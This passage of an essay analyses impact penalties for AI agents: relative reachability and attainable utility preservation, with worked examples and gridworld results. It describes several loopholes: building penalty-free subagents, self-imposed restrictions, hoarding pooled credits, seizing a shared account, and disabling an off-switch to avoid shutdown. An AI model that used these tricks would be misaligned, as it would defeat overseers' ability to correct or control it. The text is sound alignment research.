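where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could behave. The reachability discount γᵣ is a number above 0 and up to 1. If γᵣ = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.9³ = 0.729, and one the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γᵣ = 1, distance doesn't matter, and R is the highest probability of ever getting there.

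The paper builds two penalties from this quantity. Let s be the present state and s′ the baseline. Unreachability is

1 − R(s; s′)

so it depends only on whether, and how quickly, the agent could get to the baseline. Relative reachability is

(1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where the sum runs over every state x and |S| is the number of states. For each state, the formula takes the amount by which the agent has made it harder to reach than it would be from the baseline. It counts gains as zero, so easier access to one state cannot make up for lost access to another.

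The designer subtracts λ times either penalty from the task reward at every step. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the agent keeps losing points for permanent damage until the task ends, whereas with a stepwise inaction baseline it is penalized for that damage only once.

### A tank of fuel

Suppose an agent has 100 units of fuel and can burn any whole number of them. The state is the number of units left, from 0 to 100, which makes 101 states. The baseline is a full tank, and γᵣ = 1.

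From a full tank, the agent can reach every state. If it burns 40 units and cannot refill, it can still reach the 61 states from 0 to 60, but not the 40 states from 61 to 100. Relative reachability is then 40/101, or about 0.40. Unreachability is 1, because the agent cannot return to a full tank.

| Fuel burned | Unreachability, no refill | Relative reachability, no refill | Either penalty if the agent can refill |
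|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |

If the agent cannot refill, each unit it burns makes one more state unreachable, so the relative reachability penalty equals a consumption penalty of λ/101 per unit. When a refill is available, the relative reachability penalty falls to zero, but the consumption penalty still applies.

That penalty is zero only if refilling doesn't deplete another supply. Suppose the fuel comes from a depot that holds 1,000 units, nobody can restock the depot, and the state records the fuel levels of both the depot and the tank. If the agent burns 40 units and refills, its tank is full but the depot is down to 960. The states in which the depot holds more than 960 units are now unreachable. They make up 40/1,001 of all states, so the penalty is about 0.04.

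The agent loses no points for gaining fuel. If the tank can hold 200 units and the agent finds another 50, it can still reach every fuel level it could reach before, plus 50 more, and the formula ignores the improvement. The same is true if it takes the 50 units from a colleague's tank, as long as it could put them back. An agent following HOARD on the cluster would lose points only for the 5 credits it uses, provided it could still return the other 495.

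The penalty for burning the 50 units the agent found depends on the baseline. Compared with inaction from the start, the agent is back at 100 units and incurs no penalty, the same loophole that left BURN unpenalized under net accounting. Under stepwise inaction, the baseline is the 150 units the agent would have if it had not burned them, so the penalty is 50/201, or about 0.25.

Relative reachability also fails to distinguish transferring a resource from destroying it. If the agent pays a seller $40 from a $100 budget that it cannot top up, it can never again hold more than $60, and the penalty is again 40/101, even though the seller has the money. The formula measures what the agent can reach, and the agent can't make the seller give the money back. Naiff and Goel call such measures "indexical", meaning that they depend on one agent's abilities and not on the state of the world as a whole.

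With γᵣ below 1, the agent also loses points for damage that takes time to undo. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna gives the example of a broken vase that the agent could mend. The agent can still reach states with an intact vase, but they are further away than if it had walked around the vase. If γᵣ = 0.99, unreachability is about 0.10 when returning to the baseline takes 10 steps and about 0.63 when it takes 100.

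### Consumption the task requires

Some tasks require using something up. The 2018 paper contrasts an agent that breaks a vase it could have walked around with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. A rule that the agent must always be able to return to its starting state would forbid the omelette, however much someone wanted it. A penalty would allow the omelette if the reward for making it were large enough.

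The choice of penalty determines whether the agent then wastes eggs. Suppose it has 12 of them and the state is the number left, from 0 to 12. A careful method uses 3 eggs and earns 10 points. A careless one uses 6 but is quicker and earns 11. If λ = 8 and the penalty applies once, the results are:

| Method | Eggs used | Task reward | Reward after unreachability penalty | Reward after relative reachability penalty |
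|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 10 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 8 × 3/13 ≈ 8.2 |
| Careless | 6 | 11 | 11 − 8 = 3 | 11 − 8 × 6/13 ≈ 7.3 |

The unreachability penalty fails here at every value of λ. It subtracts the same amount from both methods, so the careless one always scores one point higher, and once λ reaches 11 the agent gains nothing by cooking. With relative reachability, the agent chooses the careful method for any λ between about 4.3 and 43.

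In the blog post *AI Safety*, Krakovna (2018) says that penalizing unreachability has a "what the hell effect", because an agent that has done one irreversible thing loses nothing more for doing others. The 2020 paper on future tasks by Krakovna and colleagues gives a starker example, in which an agent rewarded only for being able to return to its starting state loses the same reward whether it breaks an egg or sets the kitchen on fire.

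That paper also tested the problem in a small grid where an agent collects coins and can push boxes out of its way. The coins vanish when the agent collects them, so it cannot finish the task and also return to its starting state. An agent rewarded for reversibility left an average of two boxes per episode in irreversible positions in the two-box version and three in the three-box version, the same as without the reward. A third agent earned a reward for keeping possible future goals within reach, which in a deterministic world gives the same incentives as relative reachability. It left no boxes in irreversible positions in the two-box version, but the exact calculation ran out of memory with three boxes. With a learned approximation, the agent left an average of about one box per episode in an irreversible position in the three-box version and 0.5 in the two-box version. This is good evidence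 for counting degrees of damage, though only from a tiny world.

The designer still has to choose λ. In the 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues used the highest value they tried that let the agent complete its task. For the omelette, that rule allows a λ of 43, which gives a penalty of 3.3 points per egg. The agent would not use a fourth egg that improved the omelette by 2 points, although it would use that egg at λ = 8, where the penalty is about 0.6 points per egg.

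The formula contains no information about which eggs the recipe needs. It only penalizes the use of each egg, and the agent will use one whenever the reward for doing so exceeds the penalty. If the designer multiplied all the task rewards by 100 and left λ at 8, the careless method would be ahead by 100 points before the penalty and about 98 after it. The penalty therefore protects the spare eggs only if the designer has judged the task's value correctly.

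### Which losses matter

Relative reachability gives every state the same weight. Suppose the agent is driving a truck and needs 30 units of fuel to get home. Going from 30 units to 29 strands the truck, but it adds 1/101 to the penalty, the same as the harmless step from 31 to 30. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight, which an agent might learn from human feedback. This is easy for fuel because burning one unit from level f puts only level f out of reach, so the weight on that level is the penalty for burning that unit. A designer could give a low weight to levels above 30 and a very high weight to levels from 30 down.

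Equal weights can also value resources oddly relative to one another. If the truck's world also contains a vase, which is either intact or broken, there are 202 states. An agent that breaks the vase can no longer reach the 101 states in which the vase is intact, so the penalty is 0.5. Burning about 50 units of fuel would incur the same penalty.

Breaking the vase also lowers the penalty for burning fuel afterwards. Burning 40 units normally adds 0.40, but only 0.20 once the vase is broken, because half the states that the fuel would have kept reachable are already unreachable. Vases have the same effect on each other. If every combination of intact and broken vases is a separate state, the first broken vase adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125. The total penalty for breaking a hundred vases is then just under 1, only twice the penalty for breaking one. Unlike unreachability, relative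 reachability penalizes breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one, but it still produces a milder form of the "what the hell effect".

### How to describe a state

The penalty depends on how the state is described. The omelette example counted eggs. If the state instead records whether each of the 12 eggs is whole, there are 4,096 states, and each broken egg halves the number the agent can still reach. Using 3 eggs then gives a penalty of 0.875, and using 6 gives 0.984. At λ = 8, the careful method now nets 3 points and the careless one about 3.1, so the agent wastes eggs. The agent chooses the careful method only if λ is between about 9.1 and 11.4, a far narrower range than before.

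The AI Alignment Forum post *Reversible changes* (Stuart_Armstrong, 2019) uses a bucket of water to illustrate that whether a robot can undo a change depends on what people value about the thing it changed. The robot can reach its destination fastest by running through a shallow pool and kicking in a bucket of water that stands at the edge. If people care only about having a bucketful of water, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If someone has carefully balanced the salts in the water for an industrial process, restoring it takes a lot of work. If the water is from a late husband's last bath, nobody can restore it.

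Armstrong argues that always avoiding the bucket would not solve the problem, because almost any action destroys something that someone could conceivably value, and a robot that avoided all such losses would do nothing. He concludes that a measure of irreversible change has to include some human preferences. Krakovna replies in the comments that a designer can supply these preferences through λ and through the weights on states. λ should be low if the robot is running to put out a fire, and states in which the water is still in the bucket should have more weight if the water itself is valuable. An agent might infer some of these weights from how people have arranged things.

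Krakovna told AXRP that a useful measure probably has to include some human preferences. She was unsure whether supplying them would be easier than teaching an agent human values in general, but thought a separate penalty might at least be easier to inspect. The task looks more manageable for resources. Litres of diesel are interchangeable, so the designer can describe the tank well enough by counting litres, and can keep a separate list of unique items, such as the vial.

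### What it costs to restore a state

Even a good description leaves out the cost of reversing a change. Suppose the agent can refill its tank in one step, either at a pump for $50 or by airlift for $50,000. With γᵣ = 1, both penalties are zero in either case. With γᵣ = 0.99, they are above zero but still the same for the pump and the airlift, since discounting depends on the number of steps. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest adding a term for the reward an agent would lose on the way to each state.

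A simpler remedy is to combine relative reachability with a consumption penalty set at the cost of replacement. The agent would then lose points for the airlift fuel in proportion to its price, and further points for anything money cannot replace.

Michael Cohen, commenting on Stuart_Armstrong's post, suggests that attainable utility preservation might measure the loss directly. If the salt mixture in the bucket were lost, the best result the agent could achieve for any goal that requires it would fall by roughly the cost of making it again.

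## How attainable utility preservation treats gains and spending

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) can penalize the loss of the salt mixture even if nobody has listed salt as a resource. The designer chooses a set of goals, and the agent loses points whenever an action changes how well it could achieve them. Credits, fuel and passwords affect the penalty only by changing that ability. An agent usually raises it by taking resources and lowers it by using them up, so a single formula can discourage both hoarding and waste, depending on the version of AUP.

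### The penalty and its scale

The goals in the set are auxiliary: the agent earns nothing for pursuing them, and they serve only to measure what it could do. For auxiliary goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward the agent could collect if that were its goal and it began with action a in state s. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing for one step. Turner and colleagues define the penalty for an action as

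penalty = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|

and divide it by a scale,

scale = Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Qₙ(s, ∅)

so that the agent works with

task reward − λ × penalty / scale

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, rendering films and analysing data. If the agent does nothing, it could earn 10 points for films or 6 for data. If it spends its credits on a graphics machine, it could earn 12 for films but only 5 for data. The penalty adds the absolute values of these changes, 2 + 1 = 3, so the gain in films does not offset the loss in data. With a scale of 16, the agent loses about 0.19λ points for the purchase.

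Dividing by the scale makes the units irrelevant. If the designer multiplies every auxiliary reward by 100, the penalty and the scale both grow a hundredfold and the agent's choices stay the same. Adding a positive constant to every auxiliary reward, however, weakens the scaled penalty. At γ = 0.9, one extra point per step for each goal raises each attainable value by 10. The penalty is still 3, but the scale is now 36, so the agent loses only 0.08λ for the same purchase. A designer can avoid this by replacing the scale with the penalty for a mild reference action, since the constant then cancels out.

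The scale also limits the penalty for losses but not for gains, as long as no auxiliary reward is negative. Attainable values then cannot fall below zero, so the penalty for an action that only destroys abilities is at most λ. The penalty for an action that triples every attainable value is 2λ.

Turner and colleagues drew their auxiliary goals at random. They wanted the agent to stay able to pursue the right goal even though the designer could not yet write it down. In an interview with AXRP, Turner suggested that random goals might help because the ability to do one thing often goes with the ability to do another. An agent that dies can do neither, and one that becomes faster probably gets better at both. He admitted that he had no formal explanation when he wrote the paper. The designer still has to describe the goals in sensible terms. Goals about the position of every molecule in a room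 would have little to do with what people care about there, and Turner suggested using the same kind of description as the main reward. On the cluster, that would mean goals about finished jobs and intact files, not individual bits in memory.

### What happens if the agent waits

AUP can give a large gain only a small penalty, because it compares each action with doing nothing at that moment (the stepwise inaction baseline). Suppose an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for a job that needs 500 credits, and the agent has 100 and can draw the other 400 from the pool in one step. If it draws them now, it can do the job in the next step, and if it waits, it can do the job one step later than that. At γ = 0.99, the attainable values are 0.99 and about 0.98, so the penalty for drawing 400 credits is only about 0.01.

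If the operator will close the pool after step 2, the agent avoids almost all of the penalty by drawing in step 1. Turner and colleagues handle such cases with a long-term comparison like the one in the 2018 post. After five steps of waiting, only the agent that drew the credits can do the job, so it differs from the agent that waited by the full point.

However, the longer comparison does not help if the pool stays open. An agent that can draw credits whenever it likes already has most of the power that drawing them would bring, so AUP penalizes drawing them only lightly. This is consistent with AUP's focus on changes in power, but it does not protect the pool's other users from an agent that draws early and keeps the credits.

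The comparison also assumes that the agent can do nothing. Turner said on the AXRP podcast that some environments have no such action, such as one where the agent must always move forward through a branching tree, closing off some options at every fork. He thought a good default would keep important options open, but he didn't consider that a full account of what makes a default good.

### Two kinds of change

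Turner's original versions of AUP, published from 2018 to 2020, penalize any change in attainable utility. An agent therefore loses points when it narrows its options by spending resources, as well as when it gains power. People often summarize AUP as a penalty on gaining power, but that describes a different formula, which Turner proposed in 2020.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* describes spending resources in terms of opportunity cost and gaining them in terms of instrumental convergence. Opportunity cost arises when an agent devotes resources to one goal and can no longer use them for others. In Turner's example, an agent that makes one paperclip still has nearly all its energy for other things, whereas an agent that turns the planet into paperclips never gets the free energy back. Instrumental convergence is the pattern Omohundro described, in which the same resources help with almost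 any goal, so an agent that acquires them gets better at most goals at once.

One action can make some goals easier to attain and others harder. In another of Turner's examples, an agent stands at C on a line of four points, A, B, C and D, and can move to a neighbouring point each turn. If it moves to B, it can now reach A in one turn but can no longer reach D. With one auxiliary goal for each point, worth 1 if the agent can reach that point in a turn, the absolute penalty is 2. A penalty on only gains or only losses would be 1.

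The post also works through a case where the penalty comes entirely from losses. An agent can knock over a bucket, which paints the next square, or enter a closet through a one-way door. There are four auxiliary goals: the square is painted, the square is unpainted, the agent is in the closet, and the agent is outside it. At the start, the agent could achieve any of them. After it spills the paint, it can no longer have an unpainted square, so the average change is 1/4. After it enters the closet, it can no longer paint the square or be outside, so the average change is 1/2. Turner divides both averages by a reference impact of 0.5, which gives penalties of 0.5 and 1. If the agent's own goal is a painted square worth 1 point, it scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for spilling the paint and 0 − 1 = −1 for entering the closet, so it spills the paint and stays outside.

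Turner uses a theorem to support the claim that every useful action is penalized. If an action changes how well the agent could achieve its own goal, compared with doing nothing, then it also changes how well the agent could achieve at least one other goal. He argues that the action must make some high-scoring observation more likely, and that other goals also give that observation a high score. This argument is loose, because the action might also make low-scoring observations more likely. A simpler proof is to halve all the scores in the agent's own goal. This produces a different goal, whose attainable value changes whenever the original's does.

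The theorem guarantees only that the agent's ability to achieve one other goal changes. That goal may be nearly identical to the agent's own, and the change may be tiny. The 2018 version covers this case because it includes every goal that a computer program could calculate, with more weight on shorter programs. Nobody can compute the weighted sum over all those goals in practice. With a short list of auxiliary goals, an agent may find a way to improve its own prospects without changing its ability to achieve any goal on the list.

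Turner and colleagues explain that they penalize gains as well as losses because people have to be able to correct the agent, even though nobody minds an agent becoming better at the right goal. If the agent is about to be shut down, avoiding the shutdown raises its attainable utility for almost every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply.

### The four plans

To apply AUP to the computing cluster, suppose there is a single auxiliary goal and that the most the agent could achieve for it with S credits is

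v(S) = S / (S + 100)

With no credits the agent could achieve nothing, with 100 it could achieve half the maximum, and with 600 about 86%. We also assume that doing nothing leaves the stock unchanged, and that the agent would have to pursue the auxiliary goal with the credits it already holds. Leaving out the task reward and the scale, the penalties are the changes in v, added up over all the steps:

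| Plan | Attainable value | Gains only | Losses only | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEND | 0.5 → 0.375 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| BORROW | 0.5 → 0.833 → 0.474 | 0.333 | 0.360 | 0.693 |
| HOARD | 0.5 → 0.857 → 0.856 | 0.357 | 0.001 | 0.358 |
| BURN | 0.5 → 0.857 → 0.5 | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.714 |

The absolute version penalizes BORROW almost twice as heavily as HOARD. Taking the credits raises the agent's attainable value by about the same amount in both plans, but under BORROW the agent then returns 400 of them. Since it could have kept them by doing nothing, the formula counts the return as a loss of ability. Of BORROW's 0.360 in losses, 0.333 comes from returning the loan and 0.026 from the 10 credits the agent used. The same obstacle to repayment came up earlier with refunds and leases.

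A losses-only penalty is even harsher on borrowing. It penalizes BORROW slightly more than BURN and hardly penalizes HOARD. The gains-only penalty ranks the plans in the same order as the gross acquisition charge and, like that charge, gives the agent no reason to return a surplus.

### Ability and quantity

The first 100 credits give the agent an attainable value of 0.5, while the next 500 add only 0.357. This is why BORROW and HOARD are so close under the gains-only penalty, although the agent takes 400 credits in one and 500 in the other. Spending also reduces attainable value less when the agent has more credits. Using 5 credits reduces it by 0.013 if the agent starts with 100 and by 0.001 if it starts with 600.

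The choice of scale can reverse this pattern. Suppose an agent takes 500 credits. If we divide the change in attainable value by the attainable value under inaction, the result is 0.71 for an agent that starts with 100 credits and 0.07 for one that starts with 600. If we divide by the effect of a small reference action, using up one credit, the results are about 142 and 291. The richer agent's scaled penalty is about a tenth as large as the poorer agent's under the first method and about twice as large under the second.

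Turner's notes in the 2018 post distinguish how many dollars someone has from how many more they could earn in a year if they did their best. The second can change while the first stays the same. An agent that finds a password to an account with 2,000 credits still has 100 of its own, but if it could spend the 2,000 too, its attainable value rises from 0.5 to 0.955. Under AUP, the agent therefore needs a model of what it could do with a password, rather than a rule for counting passwords, which the holding charge needed. If the model omits the account, the penalty won't include the gain from finding the password.

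An agent's ability to achieve goals can also stay the same while the quantity of its resources changes a great deal. Attainable utility is calculated over a limited number of steps. If that number is 10 and the agent can use at most 10 credits per step, it needs no more than 100 credits for any goal. If it has 1,000, its attainable value does not change whether it wastes 900 or takes another 10,000. Turner lists this among the possible flaws of his proposal, asking what happens if an agent uses up everything except what it needs for the period. He suggests that the reference action may cover the problem. In this example it would, but only by stopping the agent from doing anything, because the reference action of using up one credit would also have no effect, and his rule is that the agent does nothing when the reference impact is zero.

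### From absolute changes to gains only

In 2020, Turner reworked the penalty for much more capable agents. His worry had shifted from broken vases to agents that take control from people, and he argued that agents would cause catastrophes mainly because power helps them achieve their own goals. He began with a single auxiliary goal, survival, which gives the agent 1 point for every step it is switched on. This goal requires no information about human values, and most ways of gaining power also make an agent harder to switch off.

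He then made four changes. An example with invented figures shows what each one does. An agent earns 1 point per step by working with its current machine. It also has spare parts. It can use them to upgrade the machine, earning nothing for one step and 2 points in every step after that, or it can sell them for 3 points and never upgrade.

At γ = 0.9, the agent's future is worth 20 points after the upgrade and 10 after the sale. In the agent's present position, its future is worth 18, because the best plan is to upgrade at once. Waiting one step leaves the agent in the same position, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 18 = 16.2.

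**Using the agent's own goal.** A capable agent might find a way to become far better at its own task without becoming any better at surviving. Turner therefore made the task itself the auxiliary goal, an idea he had floated in 2018, so that the penalty directly tracks the agent's ability to do its task. He adds that the penalty only ever subtracts reward, so the agent's attainable reward with the penalty can never exceed its attainable reward without it. Keeping the reward without the penalty low therefore keeps the penalized reward low too.

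The value Q includes the agent's reward for the current step. If the agent works for one step instead of waiting, its Q rises from 16.2 to 17.2, and it loses points just for doing its job. Turner's next formula leaves out the immediate reward and compares only the value of the agent's position after the step. The agent then loses no points for working, because working leaves the machine and the parts as they were.

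Dividing by the agent's attainable value makes the penalty smaller as the agent grows more powerful, which Turner thinks is backwards. He expects that an agent could go from 50% to 90% of the best possible result by being more useful to its designers, but that going from 90% to 99% would probably mean taking power from people. He therefore divides by what the agent gives up by waiting one step, which here is 18 − 16.2 = 1.8. If waiting is already the best option, this number is zero and the agent waits.

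When the auxiliary goal is the agent's own task, Turner penalizes only increases in the agent's ability to achieve it. Penalizing losses would discourage the agent from choosing a modest plan over the most powerful one, and from using up an opportunity that exists only once. Turner wants to permit both.

The result is

penalty = λ × max(V(after acting) − V(after waiting), 0) / (V(now) − Q(waiting))

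where V is the expected attainable value for the agent's own task. In the example, the penalties develop as follows, in multiples of λ:

| Version | Work | Upgrade | Sell the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own goal as the auxiliary goal | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Immediate reward left out | 0 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Divided by the loss from waiting | 0 | 1.11 | 4.44 |
| Increases only | 0 | 1.11 | 0 |

Until the last change, the agent loses most for the sale, which destroys an opportunity. Afterwards it loses points only for the upgrade.

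On the new scale, if the upgraded machine earned 200 points per step instead of 2, the agent would gain 200 points of future value by upgrading and give up 180 by waiting, so the penalty would again be 1.11λ. Whenever waiting changes nothing and the best available step earns no immediate reward, the penalty for that step is λ/γ, however much the agent gains. The formula can still rank the actions available in one situation, but the same penalty may correspond to a slightly better machine in one situation and an enormous increase in power in another.

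### What the gains-only formula leaves out

The agent in this example has its own reason not to sell the parts, because the sale is worth 12 points in total and the upgrade is worth 18. It has no such reason to look after things it doesn't need. If its task has nothing to do with blood samples, it can throw away a dead patient's last vial without reducing its attainable reward, and the formula wouldn't penalize such a reduction anyway. With random auxiliary goals and absolute changes, some of the goals would probably involve the vial, so the agent would lose points for throwing it away.

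A commenter on the proposal gave a more alarming example, in which an AI designing new viruses in a laboratory carelessly lets one escape. The AI would incur no penalty for the resulting pandemic, because it doesn't help the AI design viruses, but would be penalized for reading biology textbooks, because they do help. The commenter also doubted that the agent's own reward was the right auxiliary goal. If that reward captured what people want, no penalty would be needed, and if it doesn't, random goals are more likely to involve things people value.

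Gains-only AUP can penalize an agent for saving resources. Suppose a machine uses 10 credits in every step unless the agent switches it off. If the agent does nothing, the agent's stock falls from 100 to 90. If it switches the machine off, it keeps all 100, and its attainable value under the earlier function v is 0.5 instead of 0.474. That difference counts as a gain in power under gains-only AUP, whereas a consumption charge would reward the agent for switching the machine off.

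### Can a penalized agent still be useful?

Krakovna objected that the penalty on gains in Turner's 2018 version might "cripple" an agent by making it settle for worse solutions than safety requires. She accepted that the penalty counteracts the incentive to seek power. But the agent cannot tell a harmful gain from a helpful one. Suppose a button switches the agent off. The agent should leave the button alone if it belongs to the agent's supervisor, but disable it if it is just an obstacle. Disabling it raises the agent's attainable utility by the same amount in both cases, so the agent would need more information to treat them differently.

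Turner's main answer is that useful improvements tend to be narrow. In the 2018 post, he argues that refining one algorithm for the current task changes an agent's ability to achieve most goals much less than developing powerful, general methods does. Suppose there are 30 auxiliary goals with equal attainable values. If the agent buys a tool that makes it 20% better at one of them, the penalty is 0.2λ/30, or about 0.007λ. If it buys processors that make it 20% better at all of them, the penalty is 0.2λ.

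This answer is largely unavailable under the 2020 formula, because the only auxiliary goal is the task, so an improvement confined to the task counts in full. A commenter asked whether a factory agent that cuts its defect rate by changing its steel supplier has gained power or is just doing its job. The commenter also asked what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner called these good questions but did not settle them. His intuition was that being able to earn 10 points from the present position is very different from taking over the planet to guarantee 100.

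Turner also relies on how the designer chooses λ, starting with a value so high that the agent does nothing and lowering it until the agent does something helpful. This is safe if the penalty for any catastrophic plan is well above the penalty for the most far-reaching plan the designer would accept, for example ten times as high. The designer would then reach a useful agent long before a dangerous one. But nobody has shown that the 2020 formula leaves such a wide gap in a complex environment, and Turner said the question needed experiments.

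By 2021 he had another doubt, which a better formula would not resolve. He told AXRP that if companies could choose how much impact to allow their systems, competition would push each of them to allow a little more, and he expected somebody to go too far.

### Whose options

AUP measures what the agent can do, but designers want to prevent harm to people. Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, raised this with Turner using the example of a broken vase. Its owner can no longer display it, and what the robot loses seems irrelevant. Turner replied that the agent's abilities are much easier to calculate than a person's, because the designer knows which actions the agent can take but would find it much harder to list everything a person could do.

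Turner also gave a reason to expect the agent's attainable score for a goal to be connected to a person's. If people can still correct the agent, and it can still do what they want, there is a limit to how badly off they can be, because they can tell it to put things right. Without the power to correct it, its preserved abilities are of little use to them. The connection is imperfect even when they have that power. Turner noted that a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner, so its attainable score is not the same as the owner's.

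Suppose an agent changes the password of a shared account and keeps the new one. Its colleagues can no longer use the account, but the agent can restore their access, so it can still bring about almost any state of the cluster it could before, and the AUP penalty is close to zero. If the agent had deleted the account instead, it would have lost those options itself, and the absolute version would have penalized it. Changes in the agent's abilities are therefore a reasonable proxy for changes in other people's when the agent destroys something, but a poor one when it only takes control.

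When an agent spends 500 credits from a common pool that it could otherwise have drawn later, it reduces its own options and everyone else's. If it hoards the credits instead, it gains options while the pool's other users lose them. The absolute version of attainable utility preservation penalizes the agent in both cases, but the size of the penalty depends on what the credits are worth to the agent. If the other users have an urgent deadline and the agent does not, their loss could be far greater than the change in the agent's attainable utility.

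### Subagents and self-imposed limits

In the 2018 post, Turner claimed that AUP would count creating a powerful successor as about as much impact as being one. Stuart Armstrong (2020) disputes this in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. AUP compares each action with doing nothing, so an agent that does nothing incurs no penalty. It could therefore build a subagent to do its work and then stay idle while the subagent acts without penalty.

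For this to work, building the subagent must also incur little penalty. Armstrong argues that an agent can arrange this because the formula measures only what the agent could achieve if it pursued the auxiliary goals, which it will not actually do. A subagent designed to leave the agent's abilities unchanged in that hypothetical case would not affect the penalty, whatever it did in reality. He demonstrates this in a small grid world and claims that the mathematics is general, though he concedes that a large set of auxiliary goals would impose many constraints at once.

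Part of the problem remains when the baseline is inaction from the start instead of stepwise inaction. Armstrong finds that building a subagent still lets an agent get around a limit on gains, while a limit on losses mostly holds. A subagent that ignores its maker's orders adds nothing to what the maker can do, so its strength does not count as a gain. But the maker may have to give up some of its equipment to build the subagent, and that counts as a loss unless the subagent would return the equipment or use it as told. He concludes that the problem is worse for AUP, which tries to keep an agent from becoming too strong, than for relative reachability, which tries to keep an agent from losing access to states.

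On the cluster, suppose an agent starts a program that draws 500 credits for its own use and accepts no instructions. The agent's stock remains at 100, so its gains-only penalty is zero, compared with 0.357 for HOARD. But the agent loses control of the credits and could not redirect them if its plans changed. AUP works better against a simpler trick, in which the agent lends a surplus to a colleague who promises to return it. The holding charge did not apply to those credits, but AUP counts them because the agent could still ask for them back.

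Armstrong compares an agent that must satisfy both limits to a person who wants to carry little cash without losing the ability to get more. Such a person would spend or discard the cash and keep a bank card.

The argument does not require a subagent. Armstrong's general point is that the penalty depends on what an agent could do in future, so the agent can reduce it by restricting its own future actions. A penalty meant to limit what the agent is able to do then limits only what it does, which is a much weaker constraint. For example, an agent might take 500 credits and irreversibly lock them so that they pay only for its own task. If the auxiliary goals are film rendering and data analysis, the locked credits are useless for both, so the agent incurs no penalty for taking them.

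Making the task itself the auxiliary goal solves the problem of the lock, since the credits still help with the task, but it does not solve the problem for every restriction. In response to the 2020 formula, Armstrong described a subagent that briefly restricts the agent that built it if it is finished on time, but not if it is finished a step late. The restriction and the delay reduce the agent's expected reward equally, so at each step that reward is the same whether the agent keeps building or waits, and the formula registers no gain.

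Turner's 2018 proposal would penalize actions that do nothing for the agent's own goal, including some whose only purpose is to lower the penalty. But a subagent that does the agent's work helps with that goal, so the proposal would probably leave much of the subagent scheme unpenalized.

Turner basically agreed with Armstrong about self-imposed restrictions, and wondered whether some other design would give the agent no reason to adopt them. He did not think the objection was fatal, because problems that people said doomed AUP had often turned out to be faults in a single design choice that he could fix. He accepted that this problem had survived all his other improvements, and that this was some, but not strong, evidence that it was harder. His past fixes give little reason for confidence here, because the objection applies to any penalty based on what an agent could do, not just to one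 version of the formula.

Both sides of this exchange assume an agent that maximizes its penalized reward perfectly. Turner has since rejected the idea that a reward function specifies a trained system's goal, and now describes rewards as adjustments that shape what the system learns during training. If he is right, a trained agent might never look for Armstrong's loopholes, but the argument that a penalty would remove its wish for power is also weaker. In the 2021 interview, he said he leaned toward thinking there was no clean way to stop an agent from wanting power by changing what it maximizes, though he still saw a chance that some measure of its ability to pursue its main goal would work.

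## Experiments on penalizing gains, losses or both

Two research groups have compared losses-only penalties with absolute ones. Both used gridworlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time and can earn its reward with or without causing a particular side effect. Krakovna and colleagues ran their tests for the 2018 paper on relative reachability, revised in 2019. Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in 2019 and revised their paper in 2020. Neither group tested a penalty on gains alone, though Turner later briefly checked one.

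### Sushi, a vase and a box

Krakovna and her co-authors combined the three baselines (starting state, inaction from the start and stepwise inaction) with three measures: unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. For the last two measures, they also compared penalizing only losses with penalizing both gains and losses (the absolute penalty). Each agent learned a table of estimated values over 10,000 attempts at a level, and the results are averages over 20 random seeds.

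For every combination, the researchers tried eight values of the penalty weight λ between 0.1 and 300. They kept the value that did best on a score hidden from the agent, where 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 meant the side effect. The results therefore show what each penalty can achieve with a well-chosen λ, but a designer outside the laboratory would not have such a score to help choose it.

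In the sushi level, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal, and taking the diner's dish off the belt on the way doesn't shorten the trip. Without a penalty, the agent scored 0.8. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent scored 0 under both relative reachability and attainable utility because it took the dish. Both inaction baselines gave nearly perfect scores. Whether the penalty counted only losses or all changes made little difference.

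In the vase level, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it breaks, and then has time to put it back. Every penalty worked when the baseline was the starting state or stepwise inaction. When the baseline was inaction from the start, every absolute penalty led to offsetting, in which the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

In the box level, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner. Relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to take the longer, safer route under all three baselines. Unreachability scored 0 every time, because the agent cannot get back to its starting position after either push.

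Krakovna and colleagues also borrowed a level from Turner's group in which the agent is about to be switched off and can disable the off-switch to reach its goal. With inaction from the start as the baseline, the losses-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility disabled the switch, and the absolute versions left it alone. The results for this baseline are as follows:

| Penalty, compared with inaction from the start | Sushi | Vase | Box | Off-switch |
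|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Relative reachability, losses only, discounted | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Relative reachability, losses only, undiscounted | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Relative reachability, absolute | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Attainable utility, losses only | passes | mixed | passes | fails |
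| Attainable utility, absolute | passes | fails | passes | passes |

No penalty passes all four tests. Counting gains protects the off-switch, but it also penalizes the agent for rescuing the vase, which gives it a reason to undo the rescue. The undiscounted losses-only version doesn't protect the off-switch, but it gives the agent no reason to undo the rescue. The agent can always put the vase back, so taking it off the belt makes no state unreachable and incurs no penalty.

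Stepwise inaction prevents offsetting, but Krakovna and colleagues had no off-switch results for it. They also note that their off-switch result does not hold in another test, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the attempt.

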